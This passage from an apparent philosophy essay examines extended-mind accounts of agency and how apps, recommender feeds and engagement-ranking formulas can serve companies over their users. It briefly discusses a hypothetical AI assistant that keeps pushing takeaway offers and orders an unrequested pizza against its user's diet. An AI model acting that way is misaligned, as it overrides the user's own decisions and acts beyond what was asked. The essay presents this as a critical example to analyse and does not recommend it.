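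Ransom's proposal, which suits a potter very well, is a poor fit for Clowes's tools. StayFocusd works by interrupting users who have become absorbed in the wrong thing, as they want it to. Strong agency also requires people to step back and think about their motives, which is hard to do in a state of flow. Drain and Theiner's version fits the tools more easily, especially Kids Place, which a parent provides as a support that he expects the child to outgrow.

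Di Paolo, Lawler and Vaccari (2023), in *Toward an Enactive Conception of Productive Practices*, are sympathetic to Malafouris but think "material agency" is too loose, because it does not distinguish a material that is part of an agent's activity from one that merely has effects. They propose three conditions for agency. An agent continually produces and maintains itself as distinct from its surroundings. It regulates its exchanges with them, as a bird does when it adjusts its wings to the wind. It does so according to norms, so that things can go well or badly for it.

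They illustrate the difference with two building methods. The Khasi people of north-east India make bridges by guiding the roots of living trees across streams. The trees grow, repair themselves and become stronger with use, and the builders have to adapt to them over many years. Makers of traditional lime mortar burn limestone and add water, and the mixture then reacts for hours, giving off heat. Both materials are active and constrain the people who work with them, but only the trees are agents.

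StayFocusd is like the mortar. It runs all day without attention, but it does not maintain itself and has nothing at stake. Clowes writes of the "growing autonomy and agentive profile" of some technologies, but by these standards a program is not an agent just because it runs independently.

A tool that is not an agent can still become part of one, which Di Paolo and colleagues call incorporation. Their example is a blind person's cane, whose practised user feels the ground at the tip rather than the handle in the hand. They suggest testing for incorporation by asking whether the parts of a system can be separated without changing how each part works. A computer circuit is separable because it works the same way in all the different calculations it takes part in. StayFocusd seems separable too, since it counts minutes the same way whoever sets the limit. A pedestrian and a map app are perhaps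 less separable, at least while each is correcting the other.

Clowes could accept this stricter account by changing some of his vocabulary and keeping most of his argument. If he said only that artefacts support planning, and that skilled users sometimes incorporate them, he could still conclude that new artefacts may extend it. He would have to give up the suggestion that the software shares in the agency merely because it shapes the result. Di Paolo and colleagues also allow that a complex organisation may operate as an agency, with goals that no individual member controls or even fully knows. So even if an app is not an agent, the company that owns it may be one, and the company's goals may differ from the user's.

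## Agency under recommender feeds and persuasive design

A company can build its own goals into an app through a recommender system, software that selects or ranks what each user sees, usually based on records of past behaviour. Clowes's 2019 paper mentions neither recommender systems nor persuasive technology, meaning technology designed to change what its users do or think. But StayFocusd and the Fitbit both fit the latter description, and Clowes presents them as aids to agency, so he can hardly object to persuasion itself. He is concerned with who is doing the persuading and whether the user can tell.

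The paper contains a standard for judging such cases, which Clowes calls "cognitive possession". People have to make a tool their own before it can count as part of their cognitive equipment. A tool falls short if it runs on principles that its user can't easily discover, if another person controls it, or if a corporation controls it invisibly. Clowes thinks such tools are easier to interpret as limits on agency.

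Applied strictly, this standard would exclude Google Maps, because a company controls it and few people know how it picks a route. Clowes needs to say how much a user must see and control, and he partly does so in a later article.

### Cloud-Otto

In *The Internet Extended Person*, Clowes (2020) asks when an internet system could be part of a person, which he thinks is harder than being part of someone's mind. He calls such a system an "exoself", a word from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. He uses "doppelganger" for a system that looks like an exoself but undermines the person's ability to govern themselves. The name recalls evil doubles such as Mr Hyde, but the designers of a doppelganger need not mean any harm.

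Clowes's main example is Cloud-Otto, who has a smartphone where the original Otto had a notebook. Cloud-Otto enters his ten favourite places in New York into an app called WeGo, which sends him to them in turn. If he visits the Museum of Modern Art today, it drops to the bottom of the list and he will not return for nine days. Then the company emails him new terms of service, which he is too busy to read properly. Under these terms, unless he pays or opts out, WeGo sends him to whichever place visitors to the city rated highest in the past week. So far that has always been the Empire State Building, so he keeps going back there.

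WeGo still passes the usual tests for being part of Otto's mind. Otto always has it with him and trusts it without question, as Clark and Chalmers require. He has also customised it and built his habits around it, which meets Sterelny's stricter conditions. Clowes concludes that Otto needs reflective transparency as well as close integration. Reflective transparency is the degree to which a tool lets its user see and adjust how it works, and reflective opacity is the lack of it.

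This differs from transparency-in-use, in which a familiar tool drops out of the user's attention, as a hammer does when a carpenter is driving a nail. Clowes observes that the two kinds of transparency often conflict, because people seldom examine a tool that works smoothly. He thinks a tool for governing oneself needs some of both.

WeGo replaces Otto's policy with another, and Otto fails to notice. Either problem could occur without the other. If the app had been just as opaque but kept to his list, he would still be going where he had chosen to go. The opacity is harmful here because it prevents him from discovering the switch and reversing it. The company did tell him about the change and offered an opt-out, so a notice in the terms of service is evidently not enough for Clowes. He expects reflective transparency to consist mostly of controls that let people choose what information they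 get and when.

Most people would become suspicious on their third trip to the Empire State Building, but a gradual change in a newsfeed would be harder to notice because users have no list of their own to compare it with.

### Newsfeeds and photo reminders

Clowes comes closer to real feeds with Talia, an imaginary tour guide who drives a three-wheeled taxi in Lisbon. She has saved her own favourite places in Google Maps and knows why they are there. Facebook assembles her newsfeed from her personal details, the stories she has looked at before and the people she has dealt with. Clowes uses her to illustrate four properties of Cloud-Tech:

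- **Personalisation:** Talia's feed differs from everyone else's because it draws on a stored profile of her.
- **Autonomy:** the software chooses items without anyone at the company considering her case.
- **Social entanglement:** what other people do is part of the mechanism that produces her feed.
- **Reflective opacity:** she can't easily find out why a particular item appeared.

Talia's photo app suggests that she "remember the day" and shows her pictures taken on the same date years ago, favouring those that attracted attention at the time. If her friends liked a photo of a party and ignored one of her grandmother, she is more likely to see the party again. Her friends have therefore influenced what she remembers, probably without knowing it. Talia notices that these pictures can affect her thoughts for the rest of the day.

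Clowes doesn't think this automatically makes the app alien to Talia, since friends have always prompted one another's memories. He worries that she may have had no say in how the app prompts hers. He contrasts her with a cook who deliberately sharpens a knife to suit the way he works, whereas the feed may adapt itself to Talia in ways she hasn't noticed and can't control. Clowes leaves the verdict open because it depends on how she uses the service, but he thinks the four properties together give internet systems a strong tendency to become doppelgangers.

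Clowes also cites a 2014 experiment in which researchers altered Facebook's feed and found that users' moods changed. He infers that any algorithm that chooses which posts people see has similar effects, whether or not anyone intends them. This is plausible, but influence alone can't make a feed a doppelganger, since newspapers and friends alter people's moods too.

### The dieter and the pizza

Clowes, Smart and Heersmink discuss deliberate interference in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (2024). Suppose an intruder opens the original Otto's notebook while Otto sleeps and changes the museum's address from 53rd Street to 43rd Street. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, the intruder has changed one of his beliefs. The chapter also gives a counterexample to a rule against changing such a tool without its owner's consent. A fan of women's basketball relies on an app for facts about the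 sport, and its developer corrects a bug that was producing wrong answers. This also changes the fan's beliefs, but the fan would hardly object, having relied on the app to be accurate.

Consent is not always much of a safeguard either. Clowes and colleagues point out that an app may stop working if its user refuses an update. It seems more useful to ask whether a change serves the purpose the person adopted the tool for, as the basketball correction does and the switch to WeGo's popularity ranking does not.

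The chapter's most useful example for recommender systems is an AI assistant that uses records of its user's past behaviour to anticipate what they want. The user decides to go on a diet and give up takeaways. The assistant keeps presenting special offers and pictures of a favourite chicken dish, and one day a pizza arrives that the user did not order. The chapter acknowledges that the assistant may adjust in time, but until then it makes becoming a different sort of person harder for the user.

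This could happen even if the assistant is open with its user and has an accurate record of the many takeaways they bought. A policy in Bratman's sense is often a decision to stop doing what one has done before, and past behaviour is then a poor guide to what a person wants. If the dieter gives in, the assistant records another purchase and predicts the next one with more confidence. Reflective transparency would help only if the user could also tell the assistant about the diet and have it comply.

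The chapter warns that even a helpful, easy-to-use self-tracker may hide its makers' goals, though it does not treat all such technology as a threat.

Clowes's later work on language models addresses a different problem. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) explore what the extended mind and the design of language models have in common. One of their examples, Digital Andy, draws on stores of philosophical text outside the model, and they consider whether it is itself an extended system. In effect, the machine is in Otto's position, with the documents as its notebook. Their question is about what can extend a machine, and it gives no obvious reason to revise Clowes's earlier views on who should control a person's tools.

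### Whose policy a feed follows

Companies rarely publish their ranking rules, but Mbioh (2025), in *Beyond possessive agency*, reproduces a much simplified formula for TikTok that came to light through a *New York Times* investigation:

Score = (P<sub>like</sub> × V<sub>like</sub>) + (P<sub>comment</sub> × V<sub>comment</sub>) + (E<sub>playtime</sub> × V<sub>playtime</sub>) + (P<sub>play</sub> × V<sub>play</sub>)

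Each P is the estimated probability that this user will do something, such as like the video, and E is their expected watch time. Each V is the weight given to that behaviour. The videos with the highest scores go into the feed.

Suppose the woman with the Portuguese exam opens the app, which uses these invented weights: 10 for a like, 20 for a comment, 0.1 for each second of viewing and 1 for pressing play. For a grammar lesson, the software predicts a 10 per cent chance of a like, a 1 per cent chance of a comment, 20 seconds of viewing and a 50 per cent chance that she plays it. The score is 1 + 0.2 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.7. For a celebrity quarrel, the predictions are 5 per cent, 4 per cent, 45 seconds and 80 per cent, so the score is 0.5 + 0.8 + 4.5 + 0.8 = 6.6. The quarrel ranks higher even though she is twice as likely to press "like" on the lesson, and the formula doesn't take into account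 her plan to learn Portuguese.

Defenders of the feed could argue that what people watch is better evidence of what they want than what they say, and sometimes it is. But if Allcott and his colleagues are roughly right about how much social media use comes from self-control problems, much of what feeds learn from is behaviour people would like to change. The estimate covers social media use as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from ranking.

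Clowes's criteria can be put as three questions about any tool:

| Tool and user | Who sets the policy? | Can the user see it? | Can the user revise it? | Does it support the user's strong agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StayFocusd, used by Clowes | Clowes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as long as the rule still suits him |
| Kids Place, used by his son | His father | Partly | No, though he can argue | Not directly, but perhaps later |
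| A feed ranked by engagement | The company | Its general aim, but seldom the weights or the reason for each item | Only at the edges, for example by hiding posts | Unlikely |

The last verdict applies Clowes's criteria but is not his own. It concerns only the ranking rule, and people may also find friends, news or a good Portuguese teacher through a feed.

According to Mbioh, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people opt out of personalised recommendations. Opting out lets the language student reject the company's policy but not replace it with her own, such as twenty minutes a day with half the videos in Portuguese.

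### Tools that work against their users

Aagaard (2020) accuses writers in the 4E tradition, which Clowes draws on, of a "dogma of harmony", the assumption that people and their tools cooperate. He wants more attention to conflict, such as bad habits and the loss of skills. The charge partly fits Clowes's 2019 paper, since nearly all its detailed examples turn out well. But the paper's idea of the doppelganger is an answer to the charge, because Clowes invented the idea to describe tools that harm the people who rely on them.

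Bad habits are still a problem for Clowes's remedy. Someone who picks up the phone every few minutes may know exactly which app they will open and why the company wants them to open it, yet still be unable to stop. A blocker such as StayFocusd would probably help that person more than an explanation of the algorithm.

Timms (2022), in *Hostile Scaffolding*, a master's thesis at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, offers a different test. Scaffolding is hostile when it changes the mental demands of a task in a way that harms one party's interests and benefits another's. Timms identifies it by asking who suffers and who benefits, and requires the beneficiary to play a causal part in the arrangement. He distinguishes shallow cases that work mainly through cues, such as the layout of a casino, from deep ones that take over much of the mental work, such as gambling machines that track their players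 and Twitter's game-like scoring.

This test identifies cases that Clowes's emphasis on visibility could miss. A gambling machine with its odds printed on the front might still ruin people who read them. The test also explains what is wrong with WeGo, which is that the company gains from the new arrangement at Otto's expense. This explanation doesn't depend on any claim about Otto's mind.

However, Timms's question about a person's interests requires someone to decide what those interests are. A company could say that its feed serves an interest in entertainment, and a critic could call any evening of silly videos harmful. Clowes's question about whose policy a tool follows is less paternalistic, because it refers to what the user has decided. But it gives little help with people who have made no decision, probably including many who scroll through a feed. Timms's question may be better for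 them.

### Can agency belong to anyone?

Mbioh, who teaches law at the University of Kent, makes a more radical objection. He argues that British and European law treats agency as something individuals possess and platforms as neutral tools, like hammers. He thinks agency on YouTube and TikTok arises between the user and the system and belongs to neither. He borrows the term "intra-action" from the theorist Karen Barad, who holds that agency emerges from relationships rather than existing beforehand in separate parties.

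His account of the technology explains why he finds ownership implausible. Recommender systems learn from billions of interactions and constantly experiment, offering users some videos like those they have already watched and some unfamiliar ones, then adjusting to the response. Each person's viewing therefore helps to shape what other people see. Mbioh suggests that predictions of engagement may be more than 90 per cent accurate, and that at this level the systems are directing people's behaviour as much as predicting it.

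The last step is weak. Mbioh relies heavily on the law of large numbers, by which averages become more stable as the number of cases grows. This lets a casino predict its monthly takings very well without knowing what the next player will win. Accurate prediction also does not prove control. Someone can know that a friend always orders the same lunch without having made them order it. To show that recommendations direct people's behaviour, a researcher would have to change the recommendations and see whether the behaviour changed too.

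Even without that step, Mbioh's view is awkward for Clowes because it closely resembles material engagement theory. If neither people nor things possess agency, it is hard to see how Clowes can ask users to take possession of their tools.

MET does not seem able to justify Clowes's demand for ownership by itself. It can describe how a potter's skill develops through work with clay, but a feed, unlike clay, belongs to a company with commercial aims. Saying that agency emerges from the whole arrangement doesn't tell us whose purposes should prevail. To support the demand, Clowes's 2020 article relies on Bratman and on Harry Frankfurt, who held that persons can take a stand for or against their own desires.

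The two ideas are compatible if owning an ability means having authority over it, rather than having produced it alone. People make promises in languages they didn't invent, and those promises are still theirs to keep or break. Similarly, the language student may owe calendars and teachers her ability to plan and still be the one entitled to change the plan.

Mbioh seems to need something similar. He worries about people in distress, such as someone unsure whether to keep taking antidepressants. A feed might lead that person to sound medical advice or to conspiracy theories. To call one of those paths harmful, Mbioh must think it is worse for the person, regardless of who owns the agency.

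### Brains are opaque too

People can't inspect the workings of their own brains, including how a memory comes to mind, but they still consider their memories their own. If Clark and Chalmers are right that we should judge outside tools by the same standards as inner processes, it seems unfair to demand that an app be open to inspection.

Clowes answers this objection with the idea of vigilance. He draws on the philosopher Orestis Palermos, who argues that people can be responsible for their beliefs without constantly examining them, provided they would notice and respond if something went wrong. Clowes extends this idea to plans. He adds that people may develop a feel for even a very opaque system if they watch how it prompts them and can adjust to it over time.

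This is a good reply, but it changes what he should ask for. If vigilance is enough, users need only be able to notice when a tool stops serving their purposes and correct it, without understanding its algorithm. By that standard, Google Maps would qualify after all, at least for a pedestrian who can see that the route is wrong. The standard also partly answers Mbioh, who doubts that transparency can help because a constantly changing system has no fixed rule to disclose. A user could still set a limit or a goal and check whether the feed meets it.

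In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical tool that might meet this standard. Ilari, a young athlete with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, sometimes bullies his teammates when he is anxious, although he tries not to. A smartwatch detects the physical signs of an attack, buzzes and suggests a way to calm down. He probably does not know how the software recognises the signs, but he knows what the watch is for and can usually tell whether a warning was right.

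A brain can also work against the person it belongs to, as in addiction, so it does not guarantee vigilance either. But no company can change the goals of Ilari's brain overnight, the way WeGo changed Otto's list. An external tool that its owner can change this way needs safeguards that a brain does not, even if the user understands both equally poorly.
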